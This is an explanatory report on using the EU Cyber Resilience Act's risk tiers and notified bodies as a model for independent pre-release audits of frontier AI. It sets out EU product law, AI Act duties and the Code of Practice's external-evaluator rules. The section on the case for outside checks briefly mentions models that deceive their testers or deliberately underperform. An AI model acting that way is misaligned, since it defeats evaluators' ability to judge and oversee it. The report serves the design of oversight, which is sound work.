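# Tiered third-party assessment under the EU Cyber Resilience Act as a template for pre-release audits of frontier AI models

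## What is conformity assessment, and why compare it with audits of frontier AI?

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows whether a product meets the applicable legal requirements. In the European Union, makers of toys, lifts, machinery, medical devices and many other goods must complete it before they may sell them. The manufacturer can sometimes do the assessment itself, but otherwise needs an independent assessor. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, extends this system to the cybersecurity of hardware and software, and reserves the stricter procedures for products that carry more risk.

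No comparably settled system exists for the most capable AI models. Some researchers want independent experts to examine these models before release, and they have looked to older industries for ways to organise the work. The CRA is a natural candidate because it covers software, ranks products by risk and relies on private assessors under public supervision. The law is new, and its assessment duties will not apply in full until 11 December 2027.

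### How EU product law works

EU product law sets broad goals, called essential requirements, and technical standards supply the detail. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that the product meets these requirements and then put the CE mark on it. National authorities test products already on the market and act against those that fail. This is called market surveillance.

EU conformity assessment rests on two legal texts from 2008, as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* explains (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026; all four work for Germany's accreditation body). One is a regulation on how states vouch for the competence of assessors. The other is a template for later product laws, which can choose from its eight assessment procedures, or modules, lettered A to H. Together the two texts form the core of what the EU calls its New Legislative Framework.

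Bicycle helmets, for example, fall under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/425* (2016) on personal protective equipment, whose essential requirements apply to protective gear in general. A separate European standard, EN 1078, covers the details for cycle helmets. The Estonian edition, EVS's *Helmets for pedal cyclists and for users of skateboards and roller skates* (2013), gives requirements and test methods for field of vision, shock absorption, the chin strap and its fastenings, and marking.

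EN 1078 is a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written by one of three recognised organisations (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It takes legal effect once the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. From then on, a helmet that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume that it meets the essential requirements the standard covers. The European Commission stresses that manufacturers remain free to choose another technical solution. If they do, they must explain in more detail in their technical file how the product complies, according to the guidance for manufacturers in the European Union's *Conformity assessment*.

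The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, warns that a reference in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. Standards also need updating as products change. For example, a draft revision of EN 1078, CEN's *Helmets for cyclists* (2023), adds a test of how well a chin guard protects against impact.

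Who does the checking depends on the risk. The 2016 regulation sorts protective equipment into three categories:

- Category I allows self-assessment (module A), in which the manufacturer checks its own product and declares that it complies.
- Category II requires type examination (modules B and C). An outside assessor examines the design and a specimen, and the manufacturer then keeps production in line with what the assessor approved.
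- Category III starts with the same examination and adds outside supervision of production, through either random product checks or an assessment of the manufacturer's quality system.

Cycle helmets belong to category II. A certificate that the British assessor BSI (2019) issued for a flexible foam helmet in a fabric cover lists EN 1078 as its technical basis. It also requires the holder to report changes to BSI, because it covers only the design BSI assessed.

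A notified body is an assessor with the legal power to issue such certificates. It is called "notified" because the member state that authorises it notifies the Commission and the other member states. Within each state, a notifying authority assesses and designates candidates, then monitors them. Accreditation is a separate step, in which a national accreditation body attests that an assessor is technically competent. Each country has only one such body, and Jacobs and colleagues describe it as a non-profit public authority.

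Notified bodies are often private organisations. The European Commission requires them to be independent and impartial, have enough staff with the right knowledge, keep what they learn confidential and carry insurance. A manufacturer may choose any notified body designated for its kind of product, and then signs a contract with it. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised this arrangement where it applies to AI.

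The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity, accepts responsibility for the product's compliance and affixes the CE mark itself, though many shoppers take the mark for a seal from a public authority. For protective equipment, only category III products carry the notified body's identification number next to the mark. So a buyer cannot tell from the CE mark on a cycle helmet that an outside body examined the design, even though the law required it.

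The mark also does not settle whether a helmet in the shop is safe. In a joint project in 2021, authorities from nine countries had a laboratory test 70 cycling and skating helmets against EN 1078. Eleven of them, about one in six, failed on shock absorption, the property that matters most in a helmet, according to the European Commission's factsheet *Personal protective equipment*. The figures do not separate certified helmets from counterfeits, which the factsheet also warns about, so they are a poor measure of how well notified bodies do their job. But they explain why the EU keeps testing products after they reach the shops.

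The framework is under review. In its 2026 work programme, the Commission announced that it would revise the rules on standards, market surveillance and the New Legislative Framework, under the label "European product act". The Commission had not yet adopted a proposal when the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described the plan in June.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The CRA applies this method to what it calls products with digital elements. According to its opening recitals, many such products have widespread vulnerabilities and get security updates late, inconsistently or not at all, and buyers know too little to pick the safer ones. Earlier EU laws covered parts of cybersecurity, but none set binding security requirements for all digital products.

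The Act covers a wide range of hardware and software, including everyday goods such as baby monitors, connected toys and smart door locks. It also covers remote data processing that a product needs to work, such as the online service that lets owners control a smart home device from elsewhere. It does not cover websites that do not support a product's functions, or free and open-source software that its makers do not monetise, although organisations that give sustained support to open-source projects intended for commercial use have some lighter duties.

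The European Union describes the essential requirements as "objective-oriented and technology-neutral", much like those for helmets. But software, unlike a helmet, changes after sale, so the CRA expects manufacturers to take security seriously throughout a product's life, including by dealing with vulnerabilities discovered later. Most manufacturers may assess their own products, while makers of products in the higher risk classes may or must use a notified body.

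The CRA covers a product and the services it depends on. Its rules on remote data processing do not extend to the security of the manufacturer's networks and information systems as a whole. This matters for the comparison with AI because a developer's internal security is among the main things that advocates of AI audits want outsiders to examine.

The CRA entered into force on 10 December 2024, but its parts apply in stages, which the implementation page European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out:

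| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 June 2026 | The rules on notified bodies start to apply, and member states are to designate their notifying authorities |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must start reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting |
| 11 December 2026 | Target date for having enough notified bodies across the member states |
| 11 December 2027 | The whole regulation applies, including the duty to complete a conformity assessment before sale |

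In early December 2026, the CRA's reporting duty is in force but its assessment duty is still a year away, so no manufacturer has yet needed a CRA certificate to sell a product. Researchers can already study the legal design, but evidence that the method works has to come mostly from older product laws, such as the one on protective equipment, which replaced a 1989 directive.

### Frontier models and the case for an outside check

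A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that is among the most capable of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. As better models appear, a model that was frontier at release will drop out of the category without changing, unlike a bicycle helmet, which stays in category II however much other helmets improve.

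An evaluation usually means a test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or gives dangerous advice. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses a model or the organisation that runs it. A frontier AI audit is an outside check of a developer's safety and security claims and practices that uses non-public information. An auditor may run evaluations, but may also read internal records, interview staff or confirm a claim, such as how much computing power went into training. Laboratory tests of a helmet correspond to an evaluation, while the closest match to an audit is the work of a notified body, which also sees the manufacturer's technical file.

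Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders should assess AI models even though developers already test their own and know them better than anyone else does. The company that judges whether a model is safe enough to release is also competing on capability and speed, and its safety staff may come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. Even a team acting in good faith can overlook risks that a newcomer would notice, if its members work closely together. They cite tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States that found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed those problems.

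Requiring developers to publish more would not be enough, because much of the evidence is confidential, some of it for sound reasons. Developers already withhold details of how someone might misuse a model to build biological or chemical weapons, since these could help an attacker. They may also run their most dangerous systems only inside the company, or offer versions with fewer safeguards to selected customers, and nobody can learn about such systems by testing the public product. Brundage and colleagues expect the gap between what developers know and what outsiders can learn to widen as models become more complex, and as some become able to deceive their testers or underperform on purpose.

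This leaves the public to rely on either the developer, which has a stake in the answer, or outsiders, most of whom have no stake but cannot see the evidence. Some developers give outside assessors access, but usually under one-off contracts whose terms seldom become public, and the developer can influence what the assessors examine, when they examine it and what they publish.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models or promote auditing, so they have an interest in its conclusion. But the argument about access holds regardless of that interest, and access is where EU product law looks most useful. A notified body has a legal duty to be independent and to protect confidential information, and it answers to a public authority for both. Frontier AI has no comparable class of assessors with a standing right of access to models.

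The two are less alike in timing. Product law concentrates assessment at one point, before the product goes on sale. Brundage and colleagues argue that assessment of frontier AI should continue through development and deployment, because developers keep changing their systems and a finding can go out of date within days or weeks.

### Earlier comparisons, and what remains to test

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires conformity assessment, but only for "high-risk" AI systems. This category depends on use and includes certain software for education, employment and law enforcement, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. For most of the listed uses, as Jacobs and colleagues point out, the provider carries out the assessment internally, with no notified body. A general-purpose model does not need an assessment merely because it is very capable, and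 frontier models have separate duties under the Act.

Two earlier works have compared AI oversight with EU product law more directly, but neither offers a full design. *Frontier AI Auditing* briefly discusses CE marking and notified bodies in an appendix on lessons from other fields. Its main recommendations draw on other fields, notably American financial auditing. It recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its job would resemble that of a notifying authority in the EU.

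The other work starts from the CRA itself. *The AI Resilience Act*, a Stanford Law School blog post from October 2024, sketches an American law that would apply the CRA's duties for manufacturers to AI developers. They would have to build secure applications, document a risk assessment, handle vulnerabilities, inform users, correct failures and report security incidents to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Unlike the CRA, the proposal, which is labelled a "(very) rough draft", would also require a permit to develop AI at all, which the state could suspend or revoke. It has no risk classes for products, no notified bodies and no role for harmonised standards, so it lacks the CRA's means of checking compliance.

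Those three missing pieces are the ones to test against frontier AI. The CRA's tiers depend largely on what a product is for, but a general-purpose model can be used for almost anything, so models may need to be sorted on some other basis. On the supply of assessors, Brundage and colleagues list increasing the number of auditors quickly, without losing quality, among the most urgent challenges. Standards may be the hardest of the three. A laboratory can test a helmet because EN 1078 specifies both the test and the passing result, and an assessor of frontier models would need a standard that does the same for model safety.

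## How does the Cyber Resilience Act decide which products need an outside assessor?

The CRA sorts products by their main function. Two annexes list 26 categories, from password managers to smartcards, and a manufacturer whose product falls into one of them may have to use a notified body. Every other product is in a default tier, where the manufacturer can always do its own assessment.

Manufacturers decide which tier their products belong to, and *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the full text of the CRA, does not require any authority to confirm the tier before sale. A manufacturer that misjudges the tier and picks too lenient a procedure risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

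### The tiers and their criteria

| Tier | Categories on the list | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Default | None: everything the lists leave out | News apps, online shopping apps, smartphones |
| Important, class I | 19 | Browsers, password managers, antivirus software, operating systems, routers, smart door locks, fitness trackers |
| Important, class II | 4 | Firewalls, software that runs virtual machines, tamper-resistant chips |
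| Critical | 3 | Smart meter gateways, smartcards, payment terminals |

The default tier is by far the largest. When the Commission proposed the CRA in 2022, it estimated that about 90% of products would fall into it. Parliament and the member states changed the lists before they adopted the law, so the figure is only a rough guide. *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?*, a guide to the final text by the law firm CMS, gives no percentage but puts the "vast majority" of products in this tier, including connected coffee machines.

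Under Article 7, a category counts as important if it meets at least one of two criteria:

- Its products mainly perform functions critical to the cybersecurity of other products, networks or services, such as controlling who can log in or detecting intruders.
- Its products perform a function that carries a significant risk of harm, because someone who manipulated them could disrupt, control or damage many other products, or endanger users' health, security or safety.

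Antivirus software clearly meets the first criterion. Operating systems meet the second, since whoever controls one controls everything that runs on it. Baby monitors and connected toys also meet the second, because an intruder could use them to reach a child.

The boundary between the two classes of important product is much less clear. According to the recitals, an incident with a class II product might do more damage than one with a class I product. A class II product may perform a security function, another function riskier than those in class I, or both. That hardly explains why firewalls are in class II and antivirus software is in class I, since both protect other products.

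The Commission has defined the tiers more precisely for chips. It uses a scale from the Common Criteria, an international method for evaluating the security of IT products. The scale grades how well a product should resist attackers who look for weaknesses in it. A processor that helps to secure other products, for instance by storing encryption keys, belongs in class I. It moves to class II if its designers add protection against tampering and aim for level 2 or 3 on the scale. A chip designed for level 4 or above, like those in passports and bank cards, is a critical product. Chips with stronger intended protection therefore fall into stricter tiers, presumably because people trust them with more valuable secrets.

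To add a category to the critical list, the Commission must take the Article 7 criteria into account. It must also show that essential entities, such as large energy and transport operators, depend critically on these products, that incidents involving the products could seriously disrupt critical supply chains across the EU, or both. The recitals justify the three categories now on the list on the practical ground that their manufacturers already use security certification widely.

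All these criteria are for the people who write the lists, not for manufacturers classifying their own products. A risky product that matches no listed category therefore stays in the default tier until the Commission adds a category that covers it.

The tier also has no effect on how secure a product must be. All manufacturers must carry out a full risk assessment and meet the essential requirements in proportion to the risks they find. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) give the example of a company that sells two virtual private networks (VPNs), one for critical infrastructure and one for homes. Both are in class I, but the company must protect the infrastructure version against more serious threats. The tiers are coarse, since the two versions face the same assessment rules despite their different risks.

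### Core functionality

Most digital products do several things. A smartphone runs an operating system, stores passwords and opens web pages, and class I has a category for each of these functions. The CRA therefore classifies a product by its "core functionality", a term missing from the law's 51 definitions. CMS describes it as the main features and technical capabilities without which the product could not meet its intended purpose, and adds that a product has only one core functionality.

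To help manufacturers find the right category, the CRA required the Commission to describe each one in technical terms by 11 December 2025. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) does this in a few lines per category, with non-exhaustive examples. The entry for password managers, for instance, covers products that store passwords on a device or a remote server, including browser extensions, company-wide systems and hardware versions.

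The same regulation classifies products with mixed functions by their core functionality. A news app with a built-in browser is still a news app, so it stays in the default tier, although its maker must make sure the whole app is secure, including the browser. An operating system that comes with a calculator and a browser is still an operating system. A product can even do everything a listed product does and stay off the list. For example, software that automates responses to security alerts can often also collect and analyse security data, which is the core function of a class I category, but it generally stays off the list because its own core functionality is different. Smartphones stay off it for the same reason.

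The rule keeps the lists short and spares most manufacturers an outside assessment. But it also gives manufacturers some influence over their own tier, because a product's core functionality depends on its intended purpose, which the CRA defines as the use the manufacturer specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A company whose product has several strong functions can choose which to present as the main one. Market surveillance authorities can dispute that choice, but they would normally do so after the product is on sale.

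### From tier to procedure

Article 32 offers four ways to show conformity. Three of them are self-assessment (module A), type examination (modules B and C) and full quality assurance (module H), in which a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. The fourth is a European cybersecurity certificate, which outside bodies issue under separate EU-wide schemes. Which of these a manufacturer may use depends on its answers to a series of questions:

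1. Does the CRA cover the product? Medical devices and cars, for example, come under other laws. A product already on the market before 11 December 2027 comes under the assessment rules only if someone substantially modifies it after that date.
2. Does its core functionality match a listed category? If not, the manufacturer may use any of the four procedures, including self-assessment.
3. Is it a critical product? If the Commission has made certification compulsory for it, the manufacturer needs a certificate. Otherwise the class II rules apply.
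4. Is it an important product that is free and open-source software, with public technical documentation? If so, the manufacturer may again use any procedure.
5. Is it in class II? The manufacturer must then choose type examination, full quality assurance or a suitable certificate.
6. Is it in class I? The manufacturer may assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards or one of two substitutes for them. If it has not, it must choose type examination or full quality assurance.

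The answer to the last question determines who checks most of the listed products, since class I holds 19 of the 26 categories. It also makes technical standards far more important in class I than in the default tier, because a class I manufacturer that departs from them has to bring in a notified body, while a default-tier manufacturer can still assess itself.

A class I manufacturer loses the right to assess itself if it has not applied the standards, if it has applied them only in part, or if they do not exist. It has no control over the last condition. However secure its product is, it must go to a notified body if the standard is late or the Commission has not yet published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

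EU legislators anticipated this problem. In the recitals, they call it particularly important to have standards ready before the law applies, especially for class I, so that manufacturers can assess their own products and notified bodies do not become a bottleneck. According to the EU's implementation page, the first standards were due in the third quarter of 2026 and more should follow by 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the assessment duty begins.

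The first substitute for a harmonised standard is a common specification, a set of technical requirements that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission may do this only when the standards process has failed, for example because the standards organisations refused its request, missed their deadline or delivered something that does not meet the request. It must also not expect to publish a reference to a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable period, which can run to a year after the drafting deadline. A common specification could therefore arrive too late for manufacturers who need it in December 2027.

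The second substitute is a European cybersecurity certificate with an assurance level of at least "substantial". The Commission first has to specify which schemes count, and it planned to do this for the Common Criteria scheme in the fourth quarter of 2026. A certificate removes the duty to use a notified body only for the requirements it covers.

The law is less clear about a product whose manufacturer follows a standard for some requirements but not for others. The product must go to a notified body "with regard to those essential cybersecurity requirements". The phrase probably covers only the requirements for which the manufacturer did not follow the standard, but it could mean all the essential requirements.

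The class I rule gives manufacturers a strong reason to follow standards, because this spares them the fees and the wait for an outside assessor. It also leaves notified bodies more time for products that no standard covers. But nobody outside the company checks before sale whether it followed the standard. The company could misread or skip a test, and the error might surface only if an authority asked for the technical file or an attacker found the flaw.

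The class I rule requires outside assessment when it is hardest to do. If a standard is missing, the notified body must judge the product directly against broad requirements such as "an appropriate level of cybersecurity". If lawmakers copied the rule for frontier AI, every developer would need an outside assessor until a standard for model safety existed, and the first assessors would have to rely heavily on their own judgement.

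Manufacturers of Class II products need an outside assessment even if they follow every relevant standard, though the resulting presumption of conformity still makes that assessment easier.

Until a certification requirement applies to them, critical products have the same choice of assessment procedures as firewalls. The Commission can require their manufacturers to obtain a certificate at level "substantial" or higher, but only if a suitable scheme exists and is available to them. It must first consult the people affected and assess how the requirement would affect the market, including whether member states are ready to run the scheme. The European Union's implementation page lists no such requirement among its completed or planned measures.

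### The open-source exception

Free and open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and pass on. If a commercial product of this kind belongs to an important category, its manufacturer can still choose self-assessment, provided it publishes the technical documentation when it puts the product on the market. This applies even if the product is in class II and the manufacturer hasn't applied any standard.

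This requirement is demanding, because most manufacturers show that documentation only to authorities and notified bodies. It includes the risk assessment, a description of the design, the process for handling vulnerabilities and the test reports. In effect, the exception replaces a paid assessor with public review. Popular projects may get more scrutiny this way than a notified body could give them, but obscure ones may get none, since nobody has a duty to read the files. The exception does not cover critical products.

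Frontier AI developers could not safely accept the same bargain in full, because some of the evidence about their models would help attackers.

### Four products

An online shopping app is in the default tier, so its developer can assess it without outside help. The developer must still assess the risks, test the app, compile the technical documentation, sign the declaration of conformity and put the CE mark on that declaration or on the app's website. It must keep the documents available to the authorities for at least ten years. It may choose to hire a notified body.

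A password manager is in class I. If a harmonised standard for password managers is in force in December 2027 and the developer follows all of it, the developer can assess the product itself. If the developer uses its own method to synchronise passwords between devices, and that method departs from the standard, it needs a notified body to assess at least the requirements concerned. If no standard is in force, it needs a notified body to assess the whole product. The developer of a commercial open-source competitor could assess its own product in all three cases by publishing the product's documentation.

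Buyers cannot tell from the CE mark whether a password manager passed a type examination, because the notified body's number appears next to the mark only after full quality assurance. They can look up the notified body's name in the full declaration of conformity.

A firewall is in class II if its core functionality is to protect a network or system by monitoring and restricting traffic. The European Commission includes web application filters and anti-spam gateways in this category. Manufacturers of these products need an outside assessment whether or not they follow a standard, unless the open-source exception applies. A router with a built-in firewall still belongs in class I as a router, so its manufacturer may be able to assess it without outside help, even if the built-in firewall runs the same code as a separate product that requires a notified body.

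A smart meter gateway passes data between a household's energy meter and authorised companies such as the utility. It encrypts the data, contains firewall functions and can control other devices. Because the gateway has its own entry on the critical list, the built-in firewall does not affect its tier. The manufacturer cannot use self-assessment, even if it publishes the documentation. For now, the manufacturer can choose type examination or full quality assurance. A certificate will become a third option once the Commission has approved a scheme for this purpose.

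### Changing the lists

The Commission can add categories to the lists, remove them, or move them between class I and class II. It does this through a delegated act, a legal measure it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. It must first consult national experts and affected groups, including manufacturers. For the critical list, it must also assess the likely effect on the market.

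Once the Commission has adopted the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this to four. Manufacturers then normally get at least 12 months to adapt to a new important category and at least six to adapt to a new critical one, though the Commission can shorten this transition in urgent cases. A new class I category would therefore usually take effect 14 to 16 months after adoption, and a critical one eight to ten months after, not counting the time needed to prepare the act. Standards organisations might also need to write a standard for a new class I category, and until it was in force, every manufacturer in that category would need a notified body.

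Fourteen months is longer than the one-year margin in Brundage and colleagues' definition of a frontier model, so a list that named particular models could be out of date before it applied. The CRA largely avoids this problem because its lists name functions. When companies began to build AI agents into web browsers, the Commission included "browsers with AI agent integration" in its description of the browser category, which placed them in class I without an amendment to the law. The law needs amending only when a product does something that no existing category covers.

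### Where AI products fall today

Neither list has a category for chatbots or general-purpose AI models. Under the Commission's FAQs, a downloadable phone app counts as a product, but a chatbot app's core functionality normally matches no listed category. The app then falls into the default tier, and its developer can assess it without an outside assessor, however capable the underlying model is.

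That model usually runs on remote servers. If the company that makes the app also developed the server software, and the app cannot work without it, the CRA treats the servers' work as remote data processing and therefore as part of the product. If the company instead builds its app on another developer's model, cloud services developed outside its responsibility are not part of its product. A chatbot that people can use only through a website appears to be outside the CRA, since the European Commission's FAQs do not count standalone online software as a product. Whether the CRA covers a model could therefore depend on who delivers it and how.

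The Commission has since said more about remote data processing in guidance published in July 2026. Its announcement, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, describes the guidance as non-binding. A draft from earlier in the year, *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), worked through five use cases, including a banking app and a smart thermostat, but none involved a chatbot. The draft left the CRA's relationship with the AI Act to possible later guidance.

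Even for a chatbot that the CRA clearly covers, the assessment would concern cybersecurity. The developer would have to show, for example, that the product keeps out intruders, protects users' data and receives security updates. The essential requirements don't cover whether the model gives dangerous advice or deceives its users.

Some AI assistants fall into class I, under the heading "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". The European Commission describes these as products that communicate over the internet, respond to spoken or written requests in natural language, and use those requests to give access to other services or control connected devices in the home. The category includes smart speakers and assistants sold purely as software.

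A chatbot that only answers questions does not fit this description, but one that can also unlock the front door might. Assistants that book travel or send messages are harder to classify because they give access to other services, which is part of the description, but the category's title limits it to the smart home. Under either reading, the model's capability does not affect the tier, so an app built on the most capable model can remain in the default tier while a smart speaker with a weak model is in class I.

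Makers of these home assistants also face the uncertainty about standards. ETSI's *Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), the standard for their products, was still an interim draft when it was published in April 2026. ETSI expected substantial changes before final publication, planned for the second half of the year. If the standard has no legal effect by 11 December 2027, makers of new smart speakers will need a notified body or, where a suitable scheme exists, a certificate.

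Article 12 covers products that are also high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, such as certain recruitment software. A provider can satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for these systems by meeting the CRA's essential requirements and showing in the declaration of conformity that the product reaches the necessary level of protection. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness still apply. According to the recitals, the provider's risk assessment should also consider attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a system's training data, and adversarial attacks, which use inputs designed to make the system misbehave.

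A product that is also a high-risk AI system generally follows the AI Act's assessment procedure, and a notified body under that law may check the CRA requirements too if the authorities have confirmed the body's competence. The AI Act lets many providers assess themselves, but Article 12 of the CRA prevents them from using this to avoid the CRA's stricter tiers. A class II product whose provider may assess itself under the AI Act still needs an outside assessment of its cybersecurity under the CRA, though the provider can assess everything else alone. The same applies to critical products, and to class I products whose makers have not fully applied a standard or a substitute.

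## What outside checks do frontier models face before release today?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 requires an independent assessor to approve a frontier model before release. The EU comes closest, with a voluntary code whose signatories promise to bring in external evaluators. California requires developers to publish information about their risk assessments by the time they release a model. Any other outside testing requires the developer's agreement.

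### Why notified bodies assess AI systems but not models

The EU's AI Act distinguishes general-purpose models, which are components, from the systems companies build with them or with other software, such as programs that rank job applicants. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that conformity assessment applies only to high-risk systems, so the models themselves have no CE mark and no notified body assesses them.

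If a high-risk system is a safety component of a medical device, for example, medical device law sets the procedure, and the notified body that examines the device also examines the AI. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment, only biometric systems might need a notified body. These systems identify people at a distance, sort them by physical traits or infer their emotions. Their providers can avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, much like makers of class I products under the CRA.

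Recital 125 of the EU AI Act explains this limit. It says restricting third-party assessment is appropriate "at least in an initial phase", given existing certifiers' experience in product safety and the different nature of the risks. A firm that can test pacemakers may not be able to tell whether a recruitment program treats women fairly. The recital does not suggest that developers are better judges of their own systems. The Act also lets the Commission extend third-party assessment to other listed uses later, taking into account whether notified bodies have the capacity.

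Legal scholars who analysed the Commission's draft in 2021 predicted that notified bodies designated specifically under the AI Act might never have any work. The draft required a notified body only for remote biometric identification, and only until harmonised standards existed, which the Commission hoped to have in place before the law applied. The prediction was nearly right for the uses listed in the Act, as biometrics is still the only one that can require a notified body.

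Notified bodies will have a larger role in assessing AI in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, allows bodies that already work under certain product laws to assess the AI in those products, if authorities have checked their competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

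Organizations applying to become notified bodies must use codes listed in the amended Act to specify which types of AI they can assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems based on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies such as AI agents. The EU could therefore soon have notified bodies that are officially competent to assess products built on frontier models but have no mandate to assess the models themselves.

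None of these assessments is required yet. Standards and national authorities were not ready, so lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

### Assessments that the AI Office must arrange

The July amendment also rewrote Article 75, which now gives some AI systems a supervisor at EU level. This is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It has sole responsibility for:

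- systems based on a general-purpose model, if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act

National authorities still supervise some systems even if one company made both the model and the system. These are AI related to products under the EU product laws listed in the Act, AI for critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, AI that police or border authorities provide, and AI that financial institutions provide in direct connection with their financial services.

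If a high-risk system supervised by the AI Office needs a third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for having it assessed before sale. The Commission "shall entrust" the work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can immediately withdraw the task from a body that does it badly. The provider applies to the Commission for the assessment and pays the notified body directly.

Few systems meet all these conditions. Of the listed uses, only biometrics requires third-party assessment, and national authorities remain responsible for most AI in regulated products. The systems that qualify are mainly biometric ones that model developers build on their own models or that are part of very large platforms. If OpenAI sold an emotion-recognition service based on one of its models without following harmonised standards, the AI Office would have to arrange an assessment. An unrelated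 company that built the same service on the same model would normally hire a notified body itself. A general chatbot would not need an assessment, whichever company built it.

The notified body would check the service against the rules for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight, but it would not assess whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. Article 75 is still a useful precedent because a public authority entrusts the assessment to a private body and the developer pays for it, whereas under ordinary product law the manufacturer chooses its own assessor.

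### The AI Act's duties for the most capable models

Frontier models generally belong to the EU AI Act's category of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this test if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will, so a notification can arrive while the model is still in training. The developer may argue that the model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also put a model in the category on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Under the CRA, by contrast, manufacturers classify their own products, and an authority normally objects only after sale.

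All developers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, but not if they pose systemic risk.) The European Union's *Article 55* adds four duties for models with systemic risk, which have applied since 2 August 2025:

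- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

None of these duties requires an outside evaluator. The European Union's *Recital 114* calls for evaluations, particularly before a model first goes on the market, but lets developers choose internal or independent testing as appropriate. Developers also do not need permission to release their models.

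Until a harmonised standard exists, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply. A code has less legal force than a standard because it gives no presumption of conformity. Developers that follow neither must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. The July amendment also removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU, so the Commission can no longer make the present code binding in that way.

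### The Code of Practice and its external evaluators

Independent experts wrote the current code, which dates from 10 July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the work on it assumed that it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment:

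1. It identifies the systemic risks. These always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It analyses each risk, partly by evaluating the model.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria that it wrote itself and adding a safety margin.
4. If they are not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

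For each systemic risk, the signatory must have qualified external evaluators assess the model, in addition to its own staff. The chapter (European Commission, 2025) requires these evaluators to know the risk concerned, have experience evaluating models and protect confidential information. They must be financially and operationally independent of the signatory and free to reach their own conclusions. No public authority designates or monitors them, so the signatory applies these criteria itself and explains its choice to the AI Office.

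The Code is fairly specific about what evaluators should get:

| Resource | What the Code calls for |
|---|---|
| Access | As appropriate, the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Information | As appropriate, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data and earlier test results |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods |
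| Support | Sufficient computing power, staff and engineering help |

Access to a version with few safeguards matters because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make them. Testers who see only the refusals could underestimate what someone could get from the model after removing its safeguards. But the Code does not set a minimum level of access, and the phrase "as appropriate" leaves it open to dispute whether, for example, outsiders need to see the model's internal activations.

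A signatory can do without external evaluators in two situations. One is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise, and the new model must have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

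This exemption suits a cheaper or smaller version of an existing model. A model that sets new records in the relevant capabilities should not qualify, so the duty applies where it matters most. But the developer itself runs the benchmarks and makes the comparison.

The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find qualified evaluators. The developer must start looking early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and contact suitable candidates promptly. If the search fails, it may release the model without external evaluation, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A search could fail in practice. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include leading developers, reported that few organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments.

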